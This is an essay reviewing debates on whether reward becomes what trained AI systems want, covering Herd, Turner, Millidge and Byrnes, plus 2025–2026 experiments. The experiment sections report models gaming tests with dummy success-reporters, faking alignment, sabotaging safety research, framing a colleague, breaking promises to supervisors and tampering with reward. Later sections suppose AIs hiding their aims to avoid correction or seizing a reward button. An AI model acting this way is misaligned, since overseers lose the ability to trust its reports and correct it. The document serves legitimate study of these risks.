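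The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. A language model gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability, but reinforcement can only strengthen answers that come up often enough during training. Suppose a hard problem needs three shortcuts, and the model uses each of them once in 100 tries. All three will occur together about once in a million tries, which is too rare to reinforce. But if each shortcut also helps with an easier problem, reinforcement can make it common there, and the combination then becomes common too. Each update only selects among things the model already does, but many updates together can produce an answer that the base model would almost never have given.

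Herd's description therefore fits short training better than long training on problems of graded difficulty. Pretraining matters in both cases. Abdulsalam and colleagues' model built its shortcuts from steps it had already learned, and whether the shortcuts appeared depended on how pretraining had organised those steps.

Herd also contrasts language models with people, whose rewards affect what they do and pay attention to, and so what they learn to predict. Someone who enjoys her first attempt at making soup will cook more often, read recipes and notice what other cooks do, which gives her more behaviours to choose from. A language model can't influence its pretraining in this way, because its developers choose the text. Herd adds that reinforcement selects behaviour, and that any goals or values are only weakly implicit in it.

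## Is reward what a trained mind comes to want?

More training could make definite the goals that are only weakly implicit in today's AI systems. A system might then want reward itself, the things that brought reward during training, or something else. Researchers who disagree about this often start from the human brain, because people learn from reward and have complex goals of their own.

### Herd: preferences as value estimates

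In *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023), Seth Herd proposes that when people say they value something, "value" means almost what it means in reinforcement learning. His argument has four steps:

1. The brain has a critic, mainly the amygdala and related regions, which learns to predict reward and controls dopamine.
2. The critic also rates abstract things such as freedom, and subgoals such as finishing one part of a computer program.
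3. Its ratings govern choice. When people imagine the result of a plan, the critic rates that result. When they act without thinking ahead, they follow tendencies that the critic has trained.
4. An AI with a similar critic would therefore keep its preferences in one place, where people could read and edit them.

The first step has good support in animals, although dopamine carries more than one kind of signal. The second is an extrapolation. As Herd notes, most experiments involve short, simple predictions, such as a light that comes on three seconds before food. He also cites brain scans of people receiving money or social approval, and the monkeys whose dopamine neurons responded to advance information about water. These results are compatible with a critic that rates freedom, but they don't show that one exists.

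A critic that rates ideas could also reward daydreaming. One commenter thought this made an open-ended critic unworkable unless something tied it firmly to survival or social needs. Herd replied that the critic can learn which thoughts lead nowhere. Someone who spends the afternoon imagining fresh meat will be hungry by evening, and the critic will then value daydreaming less. That would work only if real rewards always have a stronger effect than imagined ones, which Herd expects but can't yet demonstrate.

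For the fourth step, Herd imagines prompting an AI to think about human flourishing and then strengthening the connections to the critic from whatever concepts are active. He acknowledges that designers would still have to identify those concepts, decide what the AI should value, and stop its values from shifting later. He also calls it "terrifyingly dangerous" to let a system choose its own subgoals.

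In today's language models, it is harder to identify a part that might correspond to wanting. GRPO trains no critic, and a model trained with PPO doesn't need its critic to write an answer. The "value neurons" that Xu and colleagues found are a possible substitute, but they predict whether the model will solve a problem, not how good an outcome would be. Increasing their activity might make a model more confident without making it want anything new.

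### Turner: reward as a shaping force

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target. His first premise is that the training algorithm uses reward to change the model. In the GRPO example with the canteen's takings, the training program used the reward to calculate changes to the model's weights, but the model never received the reward as input. The model became more likely to multiply, and it could have done so without any notion of reward.

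Turner's second premise is that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever it puts litter in a bin. Its computations at that moment are mostly about litter and bins, so the reward strengthens those. A thought about reward would grow stronger only if the robot already had it and acted on it.

The third premise is that other aims form first. By the time the robot understands that a button delivers its rewards, it already cares about litter. It can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of picking up litter, so it has a reason not to press.

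Turner disputes the common reply that training must produce something that pursues reward because it selects for high reward. Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward, such as litter ending up in bins. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet few people make that their main aim. This is a good argument against the claim that reward-seeking is inevitable, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely. Turner accepts that some people do care about reward for its own sake.

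He limited his argument to model-free training, but a reply in *when is reward ever the optimization target* points out that such training can produce a learner that does pursue reward. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network learns to choose left, and keeps choosing left after the experimenter moves the reward to the right lever. But a recurrent network of the kind Wang and colleagues trained switches to the right lever after perhaps five failures, even with its weights frozen, so it has learned to follow the reward. However, the task has no goal besides getting the reward, so the example can't show whether the network would choose a reward over finishing a job if it couldn't have both.

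Turner's second premise is also weaker for language models than for robots. A language model is trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it can think about them from the start, and reinforcement can strengthen those thoughts. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

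In the same discussion as the lever example, Herd takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks people do optimise for reward but do it badly, and that smarter learners will do it better. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that would give its user a simulated life full of the most rewarding experiences. Most people say they would refuse to enter it, which is an obvious difficulty for this view. Herd's explanation is that the suffering of the family they would leave behind is so vivid to them that it outweighs all the pleasures they can imagine.

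This explanation may support Turner's view more than Herd intends. Suppose the critic rates "my children grieve" at −8, while life in the machine would bring a reward of 10 every hour. A learner that wanted future reward would enter the machine, because it would never notice the grief once inside. A learner that chooses by how good each outcome seems *now* could stay out without making a mistake. Past rewards trained both learners' ratings, but only the first learner wants reward. Herd says he isn't sure how to test which kind of learner people are.

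### Millidge: values as concepts learned from other people

Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and machine learning, gave a third answer in 2023. He starts with the cortex, which learns to predict what a person sees, hears and reads. People often talk about fairness, loyalty and duty, so a system that learns to predict their speech well forms concepts of them, whether or not anyone rewards it for doing so.

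His next premise is that innate rewards leave much of what people do undecided. Hunger and danger produce strong signals, but someone who is fed and safe can go for hours without one. They often ask, in effect, "What should I do here?" and answer with concepts from their culture. The cortex can plan directly from such a concept. It can also signal the reward system to make acting on the concept rewarding, which trains further behaviour.

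Reward still helps to mark concepts as good or bad, but Millidge argues that this value also spreads to related concepts. If someone approves of one policy and always hears a second one mentioned alongside it, the cortex comes to represent the two as similar, and the second starts to seem good too. He thinks this is how propaganda works, and why people's opinions on logically unrelated political questions tend to go together.

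Millidge calls the proposal highly speculative. The finding that mouse visual cortex learned from unrewarded pictures supports its starting point, but a striped corridor is much simpler to learn than a concept like justice. The experiment in which students learned from arbitrary "goal" images shows that people can quickly make something rewarding by deciding to pursue it. Neither experiment shows that lasting moral values form this way.

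Herd considers the two accounts close, and they differ mainly in emphasis. Herd sees the critic as the place to intervene, while Millidge puts more weight on which concepts a learner has and how they are connected. A model trained on human text should already have something like human value concepts, so the hard part is getting reinforcement to attach to the right ones and making the result hold up under pressure.

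### Who avoids heroin, the actor or the critic?

A commenter on Herd's essay offered a counterexample. Heroin would excite the commenter's reward system, but it would be wrong to say that the commenter preferred heroin. On this view, the actor learned to avoid heroin over a life in which other things brought reward. Someone who studied the reward circuitry alone would wrongly conclude that the commenter valued the drug.

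The objection comes partly from confusing the reward signal with the critic. Heroin would produce a large reward signal in a person who took it, but if someone has never taken it, their critic has only an estimate, which could be far off. Herd answered that both the actor and the critic store what the person has learned, and that the critic probably updates faster. The decision then depends on what the world model predicts.

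Suppose the critic assigns +8 to a heroin high, −6 to withdrawal and −9 to losing one's family. Someone who thinks only of the high gets a total of +8 and takes the drug. Someone who foresees all three gets −7 and refuses. According to Herd, the actor probably governs whether the person makes the longer prediction. Avoiding heroin therefore depends on all three parts, because the world model stores the fact that heroin ruins lives, the critic evaluates how bad that is, and the actor prompts the person to think about it.

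That is a convincing answer for choices people think about, but it weakens the idea that the critic offers a way to control what people choose. If a trusted doctor announced a form of heroin with no harmful effects, the total would rise from −7 to +8 without any change in the critic. Anyone who still refused would be relying on something other than predicted outcomes, perhaps a rule about drugs or a habit of saying no.

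Turner's account explains why the size of heroin's reward matters so little: a reward that a person never receives can't train them. Some algorithms are guaranteed to find the most rewarding behaviour, but only if they try everything, and people don't. Millidge's account explains where people's knowledge of heroin comes from. Most people who avoid it have never tried it and know about it only from warnings, films and other people's lives.

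Addiction is a harder case for Herd's idea that preferences are critic values. Dopamine-driven "wanting" can grow without any increase in pleasure, so an addicted person may crave heroin and sincerely wish to be rid of the craving. Under Herd's idea, both the craving and the wish are preferences, and it isn't clear which one an engineer would find by reading the critic.

The findings on habit and working memory most seriously challenge Herd's third step. He concedes that a habitual act doesn't use the critic beforehand, but maintains that the critic still controls the act because it trained the habit. But Collins's slow learner strengthens a response whether or not it succeeded, so the critic doesn't train the habits that form this way. Editing the critic would leave such a habit in place until something else made the person choose differently often enough to form a new one. Choices based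 on working memory also bypass stored value.

Herd's estimate that the critic governs the "vast majority" of mammalian behaviour therefore looks too high. But the key presses in these experiments mattered little to participants, who did slowly learn which pictures had earned more. The critic could still rate the outcomes in the decisions people care about most. The same findings make Turner's mechanism incomplete, because repetition and reward both shape the learner, but they don't undermine his conclusion. Millidge already allows for a habit process. When rewards are rare, it is sensible to repeat the last action because it at least did no serious harm.

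### What spreads when a model learns to cheat

Language models let researchers observe directly what reward training adds. Many of the experiments involve *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, it might write a program that exits before the tests run, which a poorly designed grader counts as a pass.

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning such tricks can change a model's behaviour far more broadly. They told a model about several hacks, in its prompt or by training it on invented documents. They then trained it by reinforcement on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training in which the hacks worked. Models that learned to hack also pretended to share their trainers' aims, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users, though nobody had trained them to do so. Telling the model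 during training that hacking was acceptable largely prevented the other misbehaviour.

Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. They scored each model by its average rate of misbehaviour across six tests. When the prompt described the hacks but asked the model not to use them, the worst model still learned to hack and scored 6.4%. When the models knew the hacks only from documents, the worst scored 12.8%. Most of that score came from one test, in which the model framed a human colleague for breaking financial rules 65% of the time. A second run of the same model did so 39% of the time. In two of the four models, the documents raised the score before any reinforcement, so reading about hacking accounts for part of the effect.

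Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), left out the documents. They trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a wide range of coding tasks and let the models discover the hacks themselves. gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat", and it learned to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success. Yet both models scored about zero for misalignment on Anthropic's six tests, apart from one that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Both can become broadly misaligned when they learn by imitation instead.

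The models' hacking carried over to new tasks, as hacking also did in *Countdown-Code* (2026), but unevenly. In unfamiliar settings they often tried the first trick they came up with and gave up if it failed. In one maze task, a model could have found the reward function by looking through the files, but it rarely looked. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and at most a slight drive to use them, rather than a general desire for reward.

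How a model interprets cheating seems to matter as much as the reward. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and combined ten measures of misalignment into one score. Models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36, depending on the run. Other models received the same kind of training with a prompt saying that hacking counted as aligned behaviour. They also learned to hack, but scored about the same as models that never had. The reward for cheating was the same in both groups, so it can't explain the difference.

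The researchers then tried to instil the same belief beforehand, with about 56,000 documents presenting hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to describe hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after reinforcement it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than the hackers that had not read the documents. Documents were effective when they created a new association. One model read that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences, and it became more likely to reason that way once it had learned to hack.

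Jose and Stastny suspect that pretraining creates a link between cheating and being bad that a few hundred million words can't undo. This is close to what Millidge's account predicts, which is that a negative value attached to one concept spreads to related ones. But the evidence comes from one model and one set of tasks, and some of the increase was there before reinforcement.

### Does the model care what the grader wants?

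Yudelson and Ivanov also found that both their models sought reward more often after training than before, mainly in tasks that resembled the training or made it obvious how the score was calculated. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They used checkpoints saved during OpenAI's training of its o3 model, before any safety training. One copy of each checkpoint read invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. Another copy read documents that said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often the copies broke that promise.

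| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read the documents, so they didn't teach it to lie. The 9% is striking because the checkpoint became honest when it believed that honesty would score well, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite. During training, the grader's preferences also gained influence over trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use in code, while the relative influence of users and OpenAI's leaders changed much less.

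Højmark and colleagues also tested two reward-hacking models from Redwood Research, built on the same two models that Yudelson and Ivanov used. In a test of coding style, hacking training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi. This increase reflects something more general than a set of learned tricks, because the documents never mentioned the hacks. Still, a model could readily follow a grader's wishes when they are known and easy to satisfy, without searching hard for new ways to score.

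The experiments favour Turner's account of how reward works, combined with Millidge's emphasis on what the learner already knows. The same kind of reward had different effects depending on how the model understood what it was doing. But a language model also brings to training a concept of what the grader wants, and in o3, reinforcement seems to have strengthened choices based on that concept. This is a reason not to be confident that reward won't become an aim. Herd's proposal remains untested because none of these studies measured or edited a critic.

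The o3 results can't show that the model wanted reward for its own sake because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that seeks approval to avoid being modified would behave the same way. Their evidence of a rise also comes from a single training run. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during the training of o3 and newer models, but *models may behave differently in graded episodes* disputes OpenAI's reading of the transcripts. A sentence such as "this will get a higher reward" may only be a loose way of saying "this will work".

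Turner would count a model as a reward optimiser if it reliably chose getting reward over finishing the task when it could do only one. The closest evidence he cites is an earlier experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged Claude to tamper with its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Even a clear result in language models would be weak evidence about people, because language models read about reward before they receive any, whereas children grow attached to friends years before they hear of dopamine.

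## Could human-like social rewards make an AI care about people?

If innate rewards help children grow attached to their friends, engineers might be able to give an AI rewards that have a similar effect. Steven Byrnes has worked on this idea for years. In *My AGI safety research* (2025) he describes the plan as reverse-engineering human social instincts and putting them, or something inspired by them, into an AI's reward function. His argument has four steps:

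1. The most powerful future AI may be a reinforcement learner that works like the brain. It would have an actor, a critic and a world model, and would keep learning as it acted.
2. The reward function of such a learner strongly influences what it ends up wanting.
3. The human reward function sometimes produces people who care about others.
4. So if researchers understood how it does this, they might be able to write a reward function that makes an AI care about people.

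Byrnes says that he has no plan he trusts and that a workable reward function may not exist, but he complains that hardly anyone is looking for one. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where most researchers interested in AI study how the cortex and basal ganglia learn from reward, and few study the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply the reward.

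### Punished for lying, or for getting caught

Suppose programmers give an AI a negative reward for lying. The reward function can respond only to the lies it detects, so in practice it punishes getting caught. Say each lie adds 5 to the AI's reward and getting caught subtracts 20. If the programmers catch half of its lies, the average reward for a lie is 5 − 10 = −5, and the AI learns to be honest. If it gets better at lying and they catch only a tenth, the average is 5 − 2 = +3, and it learns to lie carefully.

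Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the AI visibly does or on the state of the world. Nearly all reward functions in AI research are behaviorist, though some, such as rewards for curiosity, are not. He expects behaviorist reward functions to eventually produce an AI that acts cooperatively while looking for chances to do otherwise.

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he contrasts this with a thought experiment about himself. An all-powerful being offers to buy his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that vaporises a planet of happy aliens. He would never see the aliens, and nobody would ever know. He would refuse, because just thinking about their suffering triggers a negative reward as real as the one from stubbing a toe. His reward function responds to his thoughts, so he would get that negative reward even without witnesses.

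An ordinary learner would soon lose this reaction, because it would learn that harming absent people has no bad consequences for itself. Byrnes suggests that the brain prevents this by updating its learned detector for the thought of another person only when innate circuits pick up a real face or voice. The rest of the time, the detector still responds to thoughts but doesn't change. He admits that this is oversimplified, and it must be, because a detector that learned only in the presence of people would never be trained on examples of their absence, so it might come to respond to everything.

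Pride may also encourage good behaviour in private. Byrnes thinks that people get a faint reward from imagining how a friend or idol would see them, and that some may do this 10,000 times a day.

This is the most original part of his proposal because it identifies a specific feature that human rewards may have and most AI rewards lack. But a learner that is penalized when it thinks about someone's pain can also avoid the penalty by thinking about something else, as people do when they hurry past a beggar, and a very capable AI might become very good at avoiding such thoughts.

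### The "Era of Experience" exchange

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, also expect AI to return to reinforcement learning. Silver led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Sutton helped invent TD learning. They argue that developers have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong model, and that this data doesn't contain discoveries nobody has made yet, so AI should learn mainly from its own experience. Their example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

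Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from experience, and they call such rewards "grounded". For example, someone who eats a cake can report that it was tasty, even if an expert who only read the recipe would have marked it down for sounding odd. Their other examples include exam results, heart rate and carbon dioxide levels.

They recognise that an AI maximising one such number wouldn't reliably do what its users wanted. As one possible answer, they suggest a neural network that chooses and combines signals to suit each user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward to correct mistakes. On a podcast, Silver applied this to the well-known worry about an AI that covers the world in paperclips. He said an AI that took account of people's distress would change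 course as soon as its paperclips began to upset them. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees with much of their forecast but thinks their reward plan would produce an AI that doesn't care whether people live or die. If the reward is based on steps counted by a fitness tracker, the AI can get more reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker or by forcing the user to exercise. If it's based on the user's feedback, the AI can force the user to give good feedback. Byrnes argues that choosing among a hundred signals doesn't help if every combination leads to something like this.

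Today, programmers who see such behaviour switch the system off, change the reward and train it again. Byrnes expects this to work, and to make money, for quite a while, but to fail once an AI can plan well enough to foresee the correction and hide its aims. If he is right, good results from early systems would be weak evidence about how later ones will behave.

Byrnes had to fill in details of the two-level scheme and says he may have misread it. His objection is strong if the AI can already coerce its users or deceive them for long periods. It is much weaker if people can still switch the AI off, because their complaints would correct many of the mistakes he describes. So the dispute depends largely on whether developers will solve the problem before AI can resist correction.

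One commenter argued that companies can't get very capable AI without learning to specify what they want, because an AI that writes convincing papers full of false results is useless. Byrnes answered that a company could wait to give the reward until it had checked the result. For example, it could tell an AI to earn a billion dollars, check the bank account and only then press a reward button. The AI would work hard for as long as it couldn't seize the button, so the company could profit without solving the specification problem. He doesn't expect this method to produce good alignment research, because a wrong argument can convince people for years.

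That reply shows how unsafe systems could be profitable, though the AI he describes would need to learn from very rare rewards. At least one company is now pursuing experience-based AI. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), a post on a personal site, Silver has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with reported initial funding of about a billion dollars.

### Does the argument need a brain-like AI?

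In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from brain-like AI, not from larger language models. One of his reasons is that a person can learn to drive in about 30 hours, while self-driving cars took dozens of experts, 15 years and, by his figure, $5 billion. Commenters pointed out that a learner driver already has years of experience of the world, and that people have spent a century designing roads for human drivers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about learning algorithms.

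Byrnes's better reason is that people keep learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that to update a language model, developers have to retrain it on what it already learned as well as the new material. Byrnes doesn't think millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years would develop new sciences and industries, the way humanity did without outside help.

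The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone supports Byrnes's programme in Asterisk, but says it depends mainly on how advanced AI will work. Many AI researchers think that a large enough language model won't need continual learning or a separate world model. If they are right, he writes, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

Events in 2026 make that condition more doubtful. Language-model agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Decoder reported in May that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In November OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems that the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the big open ones in optimisation. These results are hard to reconcile with Byrnes's view that models which draw mainly on imitation can't get far beyond human data, unless much of the progress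 came from reinforcement. But nothing so far resembles the sealed world, and the research group Epoch AI reported in October that two models asked to invent a training method achieved only 15% and 2% of the gain from a recent human one.

A new kind of AI might also share much with current AI. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) questions how new it would have to be, since it would very likely still use neural networks and probably deep learning. The more the two share, the more today's safety research should apply to the new kind.

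In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that today's models are mostly decent because they imitate people, who are mostly decent. He says that to go far beyond human knowledge, an AI must search for whatever achieves its aims, and that such a search is ruthless unless someone designs it not to be. He thinks it matters little whether this AI is a modified language model or something new.

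The argument then depends less on its first step, and part of it can be tested now. When reinforcement taught language models to cheat, only some became broadly dishonest, partly depending on how they understood the cheating. So reinforcement doesn't automatically remove what a model has learned from people. Byrnes could fairly reply that these models got most of their abilities from pretraining, and that much longer reinforcement training might remove what they learned from people.

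Seth Herd thinks reward design matters for language models in any case. He notes that most researchers study the effects of the few reward schemes already in use, and few compare alternatives. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects the problem of badly specified rewards to return in brain-like AI because its reward function will be written in code, not natural language. It isn't obvious why such an AI couldn't have a language model as its judge, as some of today's models do. Byrnes's general answer is that a learned judge changes how an AI exploits its reward but doesn't prevent the exploitation.

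### How far rewards determine motives

Byrnes uses AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing itself, to show the power of the reward function. AlphaZero becomes superhuman at winning when it gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and superhuman at losing if a programmer swaps the two signs.

In a board game, training can cover almost everything that matters. An AI acting in the world would have to judge plans nobody has tried, using its critic's estimates, which may differ from the true reward. Byrnes accepts this, and he too gives the example of people who avoid addictive drugs. Some people addicted to opioids go further and take naltrexone, which blocks the drugs' effects, so in a sense they edit their own reward function.

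We usually admire this in people, but a programmer who had written the reward function would see a system resisting its design. An AI could likewise protect an aim its programmers never intended, even if they had copied the human reward function perfectly. The second step therefore holds only in a weak form. Rewards strongly influence motives, but learners with different experience or beliefs can develop different motives from the same rewards.

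### What people learn, and the harm they do

Byrnes wants to give an AI something like the human reward function. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Butlin instead considered an AI that learns what people value and then promotes it. He asked whether human reward functions would be a good guide to those values. His test was whether a life that scored highly on reward would be good for the person living it.

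He found some reason for optimism. If people need real friendships to get much reward from being with others, a high-reward life would include good relationships as well as plenty of food and little physical suffering. If making progress in learning is also rewarding, as some researchers think, such a life would also include knowledge and skill.

But he also gave three reasons for doubt. First, the brain generates its own reward signals, so electrical stimulation might produce a "high-reward" life with nothing good in it. Second, if reward is simply pleasure, an experience machine could do the same. Third, people learn values through several systems, which may have different reward functions, or the whole framework may not fit human choice. The findings on habit and working memory don't show that different systems have different reward functions, but they give the third doubt some support,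 because much of what people do in learning experiments doesn't depend on slowly learned reward values.

Butlin counts food, sex and some social interactions as innate rewards, but people have to learn to value books, sports and particular friends, and what they learn depends on their circumstances. The same must apply to an AI. Even with human social rewards, an AI that spent its early life serving customers from a data centre might come to value quite different things from a child in a family.

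Byrnes's account of pride makes upbringing even more important. If people find it rewarding to imagine their idols' approval, someone whose idols admire cruelty will take pride in being cruel. Designers would have to choose whom the AI admires as well as what it finds rewarding. Byrnes treats the choice of training environment as part of the problem. He also thinks a brain-like AI could in principle learn and reflect on its values during its lifetime, as people do. That is reasonable, but people do so with the help of parents, schools and laws, and designers can't get that help from neuroscience.

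A more serious difficulty is that human social instincts have not always protected weaker groups from stronger ones. Byrnes cites the Europeans in the Americas who broke treaties and killed or enslaved the people who lived there as an example of what a stronger group can do to a weaker one. Most of those Europeans presumably had normal social instincts, since he estimates that more than 95% of people do. His model of the brain also reverses sympathy when the other person is an enemy, so a faithful copy of human social rewards would include spite.

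Byrnes claims only that human rewards lead to compassion "at least, sometimes", and engineers wouldn't have to copy the parts they disliked. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he adds that if people are able to bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AIs probably are too, and if people aren't, we are in trouble whatever we build. This shows that a good outcome is possible, but not that it is likely. People can usually resist or remove a cruel person, but they might not be able to do the same to an AI that was far more capable than any person and could copy itself. Such an AI would need to be more reliably kind than people are.

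### Pursuing any score too hard

Even a good measure of kindness might fail if an AI pursued it hard enough. Byrnes largely agrees, saying that reinforcement learning tends to turn "it's good if the human is happy" into trying to make the human's happiness as certain as possible, by drugging them if necessary. In what he calls *over-sculpting*, the longer training shapes an AI's desires to fit the reward function, the better the AI learns to exploit the function's errors.

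One remedy is to stop training the desires before they fit too closely. Byrnes thinks stopping everything at a set time would be too crude. It would also leave the AI with aims that depended on the order in which it happened to learn things and that might generalize strangely to new situations. The selective pause he proposes for human compassion is a compromise between the two dangers, but he says he has no elegant solution.

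Another remedy is to give the AI some desires about what happens along the way, not just about final results. An AI that wants people to end up in control could seize power now and hand it back in a century, but that plan would violate a desire for people to *remain* in control. Pride may work like this in people, who often care about how they are acting now as well as what they will achieve. But Byrnes also thinks that powerful AI will need desires about the distant future, and nobody knows how to keep those from overriding its other desires.

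### What neuroscience would have to find

Byrnes wants to use maps of the brain's wiring to test his guesses about social instincts. Marblestone suggests comparing the innate circuits of related species with different social instincts. Voles would be a natural choice, since some species form lasting pairs and their close relatives don't. Marblestone also mentions AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's idea of studying the maternal instinct, which lets a baby strongly influence a far more capable mother.

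A wiring map would show which cells connect, but an engineer would need to know what they compute. Researchers would have to find out what the innate detectors respond to and how their signals combine into a reward. They would also have to show that compassion and spite can be separated. If both depend on the same cells, and only a switch between friend and enemy determines which one occurs, engineers would need to understand what sets it.

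Experimenters would then have to find out when the learned detector for other individuals changes. Suppose they play a tone just before a rat's companion arrives, and repeat this until the detector responds to the tone alone. They then play the tone many times with no other rat present. Ordinary learning should weaken the response, but if Byrnes is right that the detector stops updating when no companion is there, the response should last. Raising animals in different social groups would show how much their later kindness depends on experience.

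The last step would be to write the circuit as a program and train artificial agents with it. The agents should refuse to harm an absent companion even when they would benefit from it and nobody could detect it, and they should keep refusing as they become better planners. Success in simple agents would still be far from showing that the circuit would work in a superintelligence. Marblestone warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to one.

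Byrnes expects the neuroscience alone to require very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. In *My AGI safety research*, he hopes that developers who notice their reward function failing will find a clear literature on the problem. That can help only if the research is ready in time and the developers notice the failure while they can still correct it.
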